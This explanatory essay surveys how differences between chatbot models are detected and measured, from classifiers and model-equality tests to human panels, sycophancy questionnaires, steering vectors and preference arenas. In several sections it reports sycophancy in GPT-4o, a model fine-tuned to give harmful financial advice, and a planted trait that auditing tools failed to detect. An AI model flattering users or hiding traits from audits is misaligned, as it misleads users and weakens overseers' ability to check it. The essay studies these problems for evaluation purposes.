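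DeepMind had already checked whether its text watermark lowered the quality of replies. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) describes a comparison of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million replies from the Gemini chatbot, with and without the watermark. According to Nature Asia, the results suggest that the version of the watermark designed to preserve quality does so. The ratings measured whether users liked a reply, so they couldn't show whether users would notice a difference in a direct comparison.

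### What software can detect

Software can find differences between models far more easily than most people can. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies from each of five chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They trained a classifier on 10,000 replies from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

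Much of the difference lay in word choice. Shuffling the words in each reply barely reduced accuracy, and for chat models the first word or word fragment alone gave about 50% accuracy. But accuracy stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the replies, so their content must have differed too. For example, ChatGPT tended to give detailed explanations, while Claude was more concise.

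Closely related models were harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to 59.8% among four sizes of Qwen2.5, where guessing would give 25%. Shared content probably also makes the task harder. *Beyond Via* (2026) applied the same method to academic abstracts polished by language models, and reached accuracies of about 80% to 90% for pairs of models and 60% for four.

A classifier needs thousands of examples, but a developer or customer may only want to know whether two sources behave identically. *Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), tests this with far fewer. It collects replies to the same prompts from both sources and compares them in pairs, counting the positions at which two replies have the same character or word fragment. The test statistic is

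average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B.

This should be close to zero if A and B are the same model. To find out how large it could get by chance, an analyst can shuffle the replies between the two sources, as with a panel's scores.

Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt from each source. Their test detected altered versions of a model with a median success rate of 77.4%. Some versions stored the model's numbers less precisely to save computing power, and others had a watermark. The test always separated different models, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, which it separated about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published versions.

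In another experiment, the researchers gave a Llama model a little extra training on computer code. The test could then detect a change in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A developer who checks only the area of the new training could therefore miss side effects elsewhere.

These tests do not show what has changed, or whether it matters. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that a hidden instruction added by the company running a model can make text-based tests wrongly indicate that the company has substituted another model. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites its finding that Model Equality Testing made this mistake with 67% of models that had not been substituted.

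Parikh's own method shows that trivial differences can identify a model. Parikh prompts a model for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell", then calculates which of 94 models would be most likely to give those answers. With forty answers, the method identifies the right model 92.5% of the time. A model that has answered "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground) when most say "lavender" will tend to give that answer again. This habit helps to identify the model but is no reason to trust or distrust it. VibeCheck, by contrast, identifies models from traits that people can recognise.

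A model can also seem different to people while software still recognises it. Parikh gave 14 models the instruction "You are Ava, a friendly assistant", and software still identified them 91% of the time using 31 questions, each asked four times. But instructions of this kind can greatly change how a model comes across to people. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that people in live chats judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a suitable persona, and much less often when it wasn't.

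### People who recognise AI writing

Most people are poor at recognising AI writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news texts and could not reliably tell those by six language models from those by human writers.

Frequent users of language models can do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether articles were written by people or AI. Journalists wrote half the articles, and language models wrote the other half from the same titles. Four of the first five freelancers rarely or never used language models for writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI text daily and was almost always right. Russell and colleagues then recruited four more people with similar experience, who also did well.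 The result is more convincing than if the researchers had picked the best performers from a large group, because the new recruits confirmed a pattern already seen.

On the first 60 articles, the five experienced users correctly identified 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly accused 3.3% of the human ones. The inexperienced group identified 56.7% but also accused about 52%. For a test with one sample at a time,

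d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms),

where z converts each percentage to a position on the standard bell curve. This gives a d′ of roughly 3.3 for the experienced users and 0.1 for the others. The inexperienced group nevertheless rated its confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experienced users' 4.39.

Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experienced users was wrong only once. Their written explanations most often mentioned these cues:

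| Cue | Share of explanations | What they noticed in AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Overused words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | "Not only ... but also", and lists of three |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Few errors, dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe writing with little humour or surprise |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Every speaker sounding alike |
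| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation |

The five did not all use the same cues, which helps explain why their combined vote was so accurate. Only one noticed how often the models invented people called Emily or Sarah, even though one of those names appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's.

Cues learned from one model could also fail on another. One person who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary had never used Claude, and on Claude's articles their detection rate fell to 80% and their false positive rate rose to 30%. Another treated contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and caught only 16.7% of the articles by o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model that used them often. A panel for chatbots could have the same problem if it learned its attributes from only one or two models.

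Russell and colleagues did not ask their experts which model had written an article. Telling a machine's article from a journalist's is probably easier than telling apart two versions of one chatbot, which share much of their training.

### Blind comparisons of chatbots

No blind test from 2026 with published results appears to have asked people to tell two versions of a chatbot apart. The closest is ellenajt's *Blind Tests*, an online quiz about music composed by AI. Visitors hear labelled pieces by Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, then two unlabelled ones, and have to say which is by Opus 4.5. The labelled pieces serve as reference standards, which Goedecke's readers lacked. The site gives no results. In aiblewmymind's *We Blind-Tested ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini* (2026), up to 134 readers voted for the best unlabelled reply rather than saying which model wrote it.

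After OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations, had 490 people compare the two models in 850 conversations on personal topics. Each person saw replies from both models without knowing which was which, marked problems with each reply and said which was better. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, and the rest were ties. Surge AI calls this a clear preference, but a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time if people had no real preference.

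Raters who did not know the models' names preferred GPT-4o and GPT-5 almost equally, but they marked GPT-4o as having a problem with sycophancy in 9% of cases and GPT-5 in 2%. They could therefore perceive a difference in flattery that their preferences did not reveal. However, the raters had no training or reference standards, and they marked "issues" rather than rating intensity, so someone who enjoyed flattery may not have reported it.

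### Detectable, perceptible and important

A difference between two models can be detectable by software, perceptible to people or important for safety, and none of these implies the others. For example, software can detect a watermark that readers miss. Surge AI's raters noticed that GPT-5 kept ending its replies with "If you like, I can ...", a habit that may be tiresome but poses little danger.

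A discrimination test may also miss a dangerous change because it is too rare. Suppose a new version gives harmful medical advice in one reply out of a thousand. A triangle test with 36 judges would use about 54 replies from the new version, so the chance that any judge saw the harmful advice would be only 5%. Other changes may be common but slight. A small increase in how much the chatbot agrees with users could be impossible to notice in three short replies and still affect somebody who talks to it every day for months.

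A developer can make judges more likely to detect a fault by choosing prompts likely to bring it out and using a forced choice about a specific attribute, such as which reply is most flattering. But the judges must first agree on what counts as flattery.

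## Which words could describe a model's character, and what would anchor them?

People who call a chatbot "sycophantic" may mean that it overpraises poor work or that it abandons a correct answer as soon as someone objects. If a panel scored models on the word without defining it, its members could agree on a score while judging different behaviors, like the wine tasters who agreed on "woody" when some meant oak and others mushroom.

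### What a usable attribute needs

If food panels are a guide, an attribute of character needs a written definition and signs that an assessor can point to in a reply. "Urges the user to decide at once" is a better attribute than "manipulative" because assessors can see it in the text, without having to guess at an intention. The attribute should overlap little with others on the list, or the panel will score the same quality twice. It should also be neutral, because assessors who dislike a reply may otherwise score it high on every unflattering word. It also needs reference standards at known intensities.

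An attribute can also be too narrow or too broad. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares automatic methods for describing how two models differ. It rejects statements such as "Model A uses '|' more often", which applies to few situations, and "Model A produces better responses", which a developer can't act on.

### Taking "sycophantic" apart

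"Sycophantic" doesn't meet the requirement that a word carry no blame, since people don't use it for replies they approve of. A panel could instead score neutral qualities in situations where a high score is clearly a fault. For example, the panel leader could choose a business plan whose serious flaws a specialist has already listed. Assessors would score only how strongly each reply praises the plan, without having to decide whether the praise is earned.

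The table applies this idea to three parts of sycophancy. It is an illustration, not a tested lexicon.

| Attribute | Prepared situation | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | The user shares a business plan with known flaws | Mentions one real strength | Calls the plan brilliant and the user gifted |
| Giving way on facts | The user disputes a correct answer but offers no evidence | Keeps the answer and explains it again | Drops the answer and apologises |
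| Endorsement | The user intends to put all their savings into one share | Advises against it and names the main risk | Urges the user to go ahead |

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreement from praise, which can occur separately. If a user says that the answer to a sum is 5 when it is 6, a model can agree without complimenting them, or call them fantastic and then correct the mistake.

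Definitions of praise vary, however. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* counts only praise of the user, such as "You are fantastic". *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) also counts praise of the user's work, arguments and decisions, and finds that these receive most of the excessive praise. A panel using the narrower definition would miss that praise.

The most thorough attempt to divide sycophancy into parts is a questionnaire. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, asked 877 people in three studies to read a conversation and rate the chatbot's side of it on a list of statements. They began with 30 statements and used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements whose ratings rise and fall together. Eight statements survived, in three groups:

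- Uncritical agreement, such as "Supported A's viewpoint", where A is the user.
- Obsequiousness, such as "Showed excessive flattery".
- Excitement, such as "Appeared excited to engage with A".

In the first study, the chatbots disagreed with users so rarely that the statements about disagreement were useless. The next two studies used conversations with chatbots instructed either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. The researchers drew these from a set of 838 conversations and also had three language models rate the whole set. The table shows how much higher the flattering chatbots scored, in points on a scale from 1 to 5.

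| | People, second study | People, third study | Three language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 1.76 | 1.19 | 2.24 to 2.55 |
| Obsequiousness | 1.65 | 1.27 | 1.97 to 2.45 |
| Excitement | 0.42 | 0.40 | 1.85 to 2.21 |

People rated the flattering chatbots as only a little more excited than the challenging ones, but the difference was large in the language models' ratings. This looks like a halo effect. Part of the gap between people's and models' ratings could also come from the choice of conversations, because people read only a small selection of them.

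A single sycophancy score would hide the different ways people react to its parts. People who rated a chatbot as more obsequious tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.26 in the second study), while those who rated it as more excited tended to trust it more (0.24). The total score had almost no correlation with trust.

The questionnaire would need changes before a panel could use it. "Excessive flattery" judges the behavior as well as describing it, and "Prioritized getting in A's good graces" requires raters to infer a motive. A chatbot that supports a user who is right can score as high for uncritical agreement as one that supports a user who is wrong. Rehani and colleagues chose this approach because many personal and moral questions have no agreed answer, but a panel leader could avoid the problem by preparing a situation in which it is known whether the user is right.

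It is also unclear how much agreement and obsequiousness overlap. Their scores correlated at 0.61 in the second study and 0.49 in the third, but the researchers had told the same chatbots to do both. To separate the two, a panel would need some replies that praise the user but disagree, and others that agree without praise.

### Asking people for words

Before chatbots became common, researchers tried to build a vocabulary of character for voice assistants. Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues (2020) borrowed a method from personality psychology in *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach*. The method assumes that if people notice a difference between individuals and talk about it, their language will eventually have a word for it.

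The researchers collected adjectives in three ways. In an online survey, they asked 135 people for five words to describe an assistant and got 228 different adjectives. In a laboratory, 30 people gave Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant tasks such as playing a song or telling a joke, then used 176 adjectives to describe the assistants. The researchers also found 383 adjectives in 30,000 online reviews. The three sources produced 626 different words in total, but only 28 appeared in all three and 493 appeared in just one. A panel that collects words in only one way will probably miss many.

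Völkel and colleagues then added an established list of 339 adjectives for human personality, which brought the total to 870. They removed slang, difficult or ambiguous words, and strong value judgments such as "awesome" and "crappy". They also removed words that describe an assistant's effect on the user, so they would keep "bored" but not "boring". Where two words were opposites, they kept only the positive one. They then merged synonyms and did a final manual review, which left 349 adjectives.

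Finally, 744 people rated the assistant they had used most on every adjective. Factor analysis produced ten dimensions, which the researchers named confrontational, dysfunctional, serviceable, unstable, approachable, social-entertaining, social-inclined, social-assisting, self-conscious and artificial. These do not match the "Big Five" dimensions psychologists use for people (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). "Artificial", for example, covers words such as "robotic" and "fake".

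The adjectives are a better starting point for a panel than the dimensions. Each person rated a single assistant from memory, and there were only three assistants, so the dimensions may mostly reflect differences between the raters. Someone whose assistant kept mishearing them might have rated it high on "negligent", "clumsy" and "rude". The scores for confrontational and unstable overlapped a lot, with a correlation of 0.64. None of the ten dimensions is mainly about flattery or candour, perhaps because few people asked these assistants for an opinion.

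Users of language models have since developed their own informal vocabulary. For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people, mostly technical users, and 86% said they had used a model that "felt" significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The researchers also analysed 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums, videos and news sites. People judged qualities including clarity, tone, handling of ambiguity, loss of control and "workflow fit". A panel could define and score some of these, but workflow fit depends on who is using the model, so it belongs with ratings of liking rather than descriptions of the model.

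### Letting a language model propose the words

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to find words for how two models differ when they answer the same prompts. GPT-4o reads pairs of replies in batches of five and proposes axes on which they differ, each with a low and a high end, such as "formal" and "friendly". The system keeps the axes that come up most often.

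Two other language models then judge whether A's reply in each pair is higher on the axis (+1), lower (−1) or about the same (0). Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and the system records a 0 if the order changes the judge's answer.

An axis has to pass two tests. The first is whether the judges agree, measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the judges agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The system drops any axis with a kappa below 0.2, which is a low bar. If both judges chose A half the time and never called a tie, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance, and 60% agreement would be enough for the axis to pass.

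The second test is whether the axis separates the models. The separability score is the average of the judges' verdicts,

s = (1/n) Σ v(p),

where v(p) is the combined verdict on prompt p and n is the number of prompts. If A's reply is friendlier on 40 prompts out of 100, B's on 30 and neither on the rest, s is (40 − 30)/100, or 0.10. The system requires a score at least 0.05 from zero, which would be weak evidence in a small sample. With 100 prompts and no ties, two identical models would reach it by chance about 60% of the time.

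The system then generates new axes that might separate the pairs of replies that the surviving axes failed to assign to the right model. It usually does this for three rounds.

Dunlap and colleagues tried the system on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a preference arena, in which Llama-3-70B had competed against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Llama's replies were friendlier and funnier, used more formatting and commented less on ethics. Using ten axes, a simple classifier correctly identified which model had written each reply 80% of the time and predicted which reply the user had preferred 61% of the time. Guessing would give 50% for both.

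A general list of ten axes that GPT-4o had written in advance scored 72% for identity and also 61% for preference. Looking at the replies therefore helped the system find words that separated these models, but not words that explained what users liked. Dunlap and colleagues also want a good axis to predict preference, but they assume each axis does this instead of having the system test it. A panel concerned with safety should drop this requirement, since a change in candour may matter even if it doesn't affect any user's vote.

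The judges' agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.64 for bold and italic text to 0.32 for personal pronouns. Software can count pronouns, and Llama used "I", "we" and "you" three times as often as its rivals, so the low agreement on pronouns probably comes more from the judges than from any vagueness in the attribute.

Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with an earlier study in which 200 annotators described how ChatGPT's answers differed from human ones. VibeCheck found most of the same differences, but missed that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts and that it kept to the literal question where a human would pick up hidden meanings or move to a related point. Dunlap and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o overlooked these because they are weaknesses of GPT models. Invented facts are also hard to notice from the text alone, so a panel would need the correct facts to check against.

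### What later tools added

VibeCheck can produce different axes each time it runs, which makes it hard to follow a model over time. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, mostly use a fixed list of traits, which they compiled from research, online discussions and automatic tools including VibeCheck. A language model decides which of two replies shows more of each trait, and the toolkit calculates

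strength = κ × relevance.

Here κ measures how well the choice of reply matches the model being studied, and relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one reply over the other. Strength runs from −1 to 1.

Using the toolkit, Findeis and colleagues found large differences between the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public and the one that competed on Chatbot Arena. The arena version scored 0.97 for being more verbose and 0.95 for being more enthusiastic. They also compared Claude, GPT and Gemini models released over about a year with GPT-4o. The three families became more alike in how much they complimented users, while the GPT models' character changed more from version to version than Claude's or Gemini's.

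Multiplying how often a trait appears by how reliably it distinguishes the models can make a rare but serious trait look trivial. A trait that appears in 3% of pairs and always comes from the same model has a strength of 0.03, the same as a trait that appears in every pair but barely distinguishes the models. Kempf and colleagues object to a similar combined score for this reason, and separately report how often a behaviour appears and how reliably it identifies the right model.

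Kempf and colleagues tested two automatic methods on models with planted traits. One was an improved version of the VibeCheck approach. The other used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's internal activity into separate features, to see which features one model's replies triggered more often. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reported that the autoencoder method found bigger differences than two methods based on language models, at lower cost. Kempf and colleagues found their two methods about equally accurate, but the descriptions that a language model wrote for the VibeCheck-style method were easier to use. For example, that method reported that one model "uses tables", while the autoencoder method identified the vertical bars and hyphens that form them.

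One of the test models had received extra training on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. The VibeCheck-style description of this behaviour applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts but identified the right model every time it applied. The other model had learned to assume that the user was a woman, and neither method detected this. On closer inspection, the researchers found that the model had never stated this assumption in its replies. Few of the 1,000 prompts, which came from ordinary chatbot conversations, gave it any reason to. A human panel reading the same replies would also have missed the trait.

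These tools could suggest words for differences between samples, which is part of what a panel does in its first session. For example, Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found an undocumented rise in the use of tables, from 0.7% of replies to 13.9%. But neither VibeCheck nor its successors provide reference standards for those words.

### Twelve axes, one prompt each

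A pilot study published online in 2026 borrows the word "terroir" from winemaking, where it means the soil, climate and other conditions that shape a wine, and uses it for the training data, methods and company culture that shape a model. Versions of Grok, Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each answered one prompt for each of twelve axes, including confidence, verbosity and willingness to disagree. A single AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had written them.

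The highest and lowest of the five models' scores differed by at least three points on seven axes and by two on the other five. The author takes this as evidence that the instrument can tell models apart, but the differences may be noise. If all five models had the same disposition and each score contained a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest and lowest scores would still differ by about 2.3 points on average. To measure the error, the author would have to give each model several prompts per axis and have the answers scored more than once.

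The same problem affects the pilot's most striking result. Before the test, the author predicted all 60 scores from long experience with the models, and 22 predictions were wrong by three points or more. The author concludes that impressions are unreliable and that the instrument is needed, but a prediction can also miss because the measurement is wrong. The author expected Claude to score 6 for strictness about content, and it scored 2 based on one creative-writing request about a con artist. All five models scored between 1 and 3 on that prompt, so it may have been a request that few models would refuse. The author acknowledges this possibility and describes both the scores and the resulting advice about which model to use for medical or legal work as provisional.

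Some of the axes also combine separate qualities. The low end of one is "flatters reflexively, avoids contradiction", so a model that praises users warmly and then corrects them has no clear place on it.

The pilot's best idea is to measure even-handedness by asking a model the same question about two opposing politicians and comparing the tone and structure of the answers. Neither answer alone would reveal a bias. A panel could use paired prompts for other attributes, for example by submitting the same essay once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's.

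### Samples with a known amount of a trait

A food panel can make a standard for sweetness by dissolving more or less sugar in water. Persona vectors, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, may allow something similar for character. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find the direction in these numbers that corresponds to a trait. Starting from a description of the trait, an automatic procedure collects activations from replies that show it and replies that don't. The persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

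v = average with the trait − average without it.

Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes, which researchers call steering, changes its activations from h to

h′ = h + αv.

A larger α should produce more of the trait, and a negative α should suppress it. The same model can then answer the same prompt with different amounts of flattery, for example.

But we can't tell from the dose, α, how strong the trait will seem to a reader. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) examined 50 behaviours and found that the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the behaviour appeared in the replies. In *PERSONA* (2026), language models from three organisations judged steered replies, and the scores they gave rose with the dose until they reached a ceiling. So someone has to measure the intensity of each sample.

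The closest thing to a calibrated set of samples comes from research on AI companionship. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) steered a Llama model to seek or avoid a relationship with the user. They trained the steering vector on pairs of contrasting replies rather than computing it by subtracting averages. Then 297 people read or held conversations at different steering strengths and rated the model on six scales, such as cold to warm and tool to friend. Their ratings rose linearly with steering strength, and the replies stayed coherent at strengths between −1 and +1.

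In a later four-week trial with about 2,000 people, participants found the model most engaging at a dose of +0.5 and liked it less at +1. A panel that ranked these samples by how much they liked them would therefore not have put the strongest first.

However, the model's score on tests of sycophancy also rose, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. Assessors who learned "warmth" from these replies might learn to score flattery along with it, much as the coffee panel could have learned the wrong meaning of "nutty" from rancid hazelnuts.

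For other traits, there is less evidence that people perceive the intended differences. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) reports how often people correctly recognised a trait that researchers had changed by steering:

| Trait | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 98% | 94% |
| Neuroticism | 95% | 92% |
| Extraversion | 65% | 74% |
| Agreeableness | 58% | 78% |
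| Openness | 30% | 50% |

Agreeableness is probably the closest of these traits to sycophancy, and people recognised it much less often than the language model did. Recognising a trait is also easier than grading it. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five raters each made 200 comparisons, including some between different intensities of the same emotion. Their choices broadly matched an AI judge's, but by smaller margins. The raters were the paper's authors, who expected the higher intensities to seem stronger. *Steering at the Source* (2026) covers sycophancy itself and reports that its AI judge's scores were consistent with human evaluations.

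Developers can also give a finished model a trait by fine-tuning it on selected examples, but this can have large side effects. The model that Kempf and colleagues tested for risky financial advice wrote replies averaging 68 tokens (words or word fragments), compared with 496 for the original. If a panel used the two models as standards for recklessness, its assessors might learn to score short replies as reckless.

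No published study appears to have trained a panel with steered or fine-tuned models, so using them as reference standards is only a proposal. A panel leader could generate replies at several strengths of steering or fine-tuning, discard any that differed noticeably in length or coherence, and ask people who did not know the strengths to rate the rest for intensity. Replies that a second group rated in the same order could become standards. The panel would need to store only the text, which does not degrade. It would need several replies at each level so that assessors learned the attribute rather than one example.

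Some attributes may not need steering. For giving way on facts, a panel could define the scale by how many unsupported objections a model receives before abandoning a correct answer. A model that gives in at the first objection would mark the top of the scale, and one that keeps its answer after five would mark the bottom.

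## What do preference arenas measure?

Preference arenas collect votes without giving voters a list of attributes to judge. The leading one, Arena, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. According to Arena's *How It Works*, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

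### From votes to ratings

A simple count of wins would be unfair to a model that had mostly faced strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for strength. The chance that model A beats model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where D is A's rating minus B's. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 200 points means 76%. A computer looks for the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most probable.

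The ratings of two models can therefore be compared even if the models have never competed against each other. If A beats B in 64% of their contests and B beats C in 64% of theirs, each pair's ratings will be 100 points apart, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. Ratings are meaningful only relative to each other, so they could stay exactly the same if every model on the site became more flattering at the same rate.

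The gaps between the top models are small. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first for software and IT questions with 1,549 points, and GPT-6 Astra fifteenth with 1,527. By the formula, Gemini 4 Carbon would beat GPT-6 Astra only 53% of the time.

### Two different models with the same rating

Suppose 100 people compare a blunt model with a warm one that knows just as much. Half always choose the blunt answer and half always choose the warm one, so the models tie, just as two copies of the same model would. If the site later attracts a crowd in which 64% prefer warmth, the warm model will lead by 100 points although neither model has changed.

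In Surge AI's blind comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, people's preferences were almost evenly split, even though they noticed sycophancy more often in GPT-4o.

In the terms of sensory science, an arena vote is a hedonic judgement by an untrained consumer. Arena's founders were open about this. A presentation of *Chatbot Arena* by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues describes human satisfaction as "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Asking a lot of people is the right way for a developer to find out which model people like, and a trained panel would be a poor substitute.

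### What arenas do well

Arenas have several advantages over a laboratory test. Visitors bring their own problems, so the prompts reflect what at least some people want from a chatbot. New prompts arrive every day, which makes it hard for a developer to train a model on the answers. Hiding the models' names prevents a famous brand from influencing the vote.

Large numbers of votes make the averages precise. For a model facing evenly matched opponents whose ratings are already well known, the 95% margin of error is about 680/√n points, where n is the number of votes. The margin is 22 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum for a place on Arena's leaderboard, and 7 points after 10,000. It would take about 460,000 direct contests to distinguish two models whose true ratings differ by one point. Arena now shows a "rank spread" beside each score, which gives the best and worst ranks the model could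 plausibly have.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, ran a version of the hidden-duplicate test that many wine judges failed. They secretly entered the same small model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between the two copies. They present this as a sign that entering a model more than once gives a developer an advantage. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that each score had a margin of about 20 points, so the two agree within the expected error. Headlines usually report ranks, though, and those were not as repeatable as they should have been.

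### Length, formatting and tone

In 2024 many people were surprised that GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above versions of Claude that they found better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, tests whether the style of the answers was responsible. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …).

Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in item response theory, and β_A and β_B are the models' strengths before conversion to the usual scale. Each z is a difference in style between the two answers, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases, and each γ measures how much that difference affects the vote. The difference in length is

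z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then rescales. Dividing by the total means that 20 extra words matter a lot in a 20-word answer and very little in a 500-word one.

Length mattered most, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win 56% of the time, an advantage of 43 rating points. When LMSYS left length out of the model, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, so much of voters' apparent preference for lists was probably a preference for longer answers.

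With the style terms included, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

In April 2025 the site's staff extended the method to tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues used a language model to sort chatbots' replies into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. Very negative replies did better than mildly negative ones, which Chen and colleagues attributed to users who had asked the chatbot to insult them.

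Those percentages don't isolate the effect of tone, because cheerful replies may also have been longer or come from better models. In the full regression, the coefficient for a very positive tone was only 0.029, compared with 0.238 for length. The number of emojis made almost no difference. Even so, Grok-3 and the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered fell in the ranking once the analysis controlled for tone, and Claude 3.7 rose.

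Style control has two weaknesses. First, its data come from ordinary votes rather than an experiment. A worked explanation makes a mathematical answer both longer and better, so correcting for length may also remove some credit for quality, as LMSYS acknowledges. Second, the method corrects only for features that someone has chosen to measure, so a model that flatters users in short, plain sentences would keep all the points it gained from flattery.

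### Testing in private

The model on a leaderboard may also differ from the one people can use, as happened with Llama 4. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta should have made clear that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The public version was much less wordy and enthusiastic than that entry.

Singh and colleagues then examined how companies chose their entries. They combined records of two million contests and found that Meta had tested 27 anonymous versions before the release of Llama 4. A company could test many versions and publish only the best score.

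Even if all 27 versions had been identical, with 1,000 votes each, the highest scorer would on average have come out about 22 points above its true rating by luck. LMArena and its critics disagree about how large this effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena replies that the simulation depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. LMArena's own estimate is a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. A rough calculation from the margin of error gives 14 points for the same case, so LMArena's figure is more believable for luck alone.

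However, a company's test versions usually differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, a gap slightly bigger than chance would normally produce. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. That is a fair answer if "best" means the model people like most. But a company that keeps the most popular of 27 versions is selecting for whatever wins votes. If voters like flattery, it may select the most flattering version, which will also do well in new votes.

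The two sides also disagree about data. Companies that test more models receive more users' prompts, and Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had received 20.4% and 19.2% of all the site's data. When they raised the proportion of this data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to do well on arena-like prompts, but not that human voters would have liked it more.

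LMArena and its critics disagree about open models' share of the site mostly because they define "open" differently. LMArena says that the critics put the share at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. The critics' figure (8.9% in their paper) covers only fully open-source models. They count models whose weights anyone can download separately, at 29.7%, and the two categories add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

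Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the critics work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, and the arena's operators were defending their product.

Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so also has a commercial reason to criticise arenas, cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's pursuit of a high arena rank was a major cause of ChatGPT's sycophancy. It quotes a memo in which Sam Altman wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena". OpenAI itself attributes the sycophancy to several changes, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings. The two explanations are compatible, since in both OpenAI was training its model to be liked.

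### How Arena works in late 2026

Arena has adopted some of the critics' suggestions. Its policy in force since April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), still allows companies to test several unreleased versions in private. If one is later released, its score stays "preliminary" until it has enough new votes. The site publishes a list of retired models, and its calculation compensates for showing some models more often than others.

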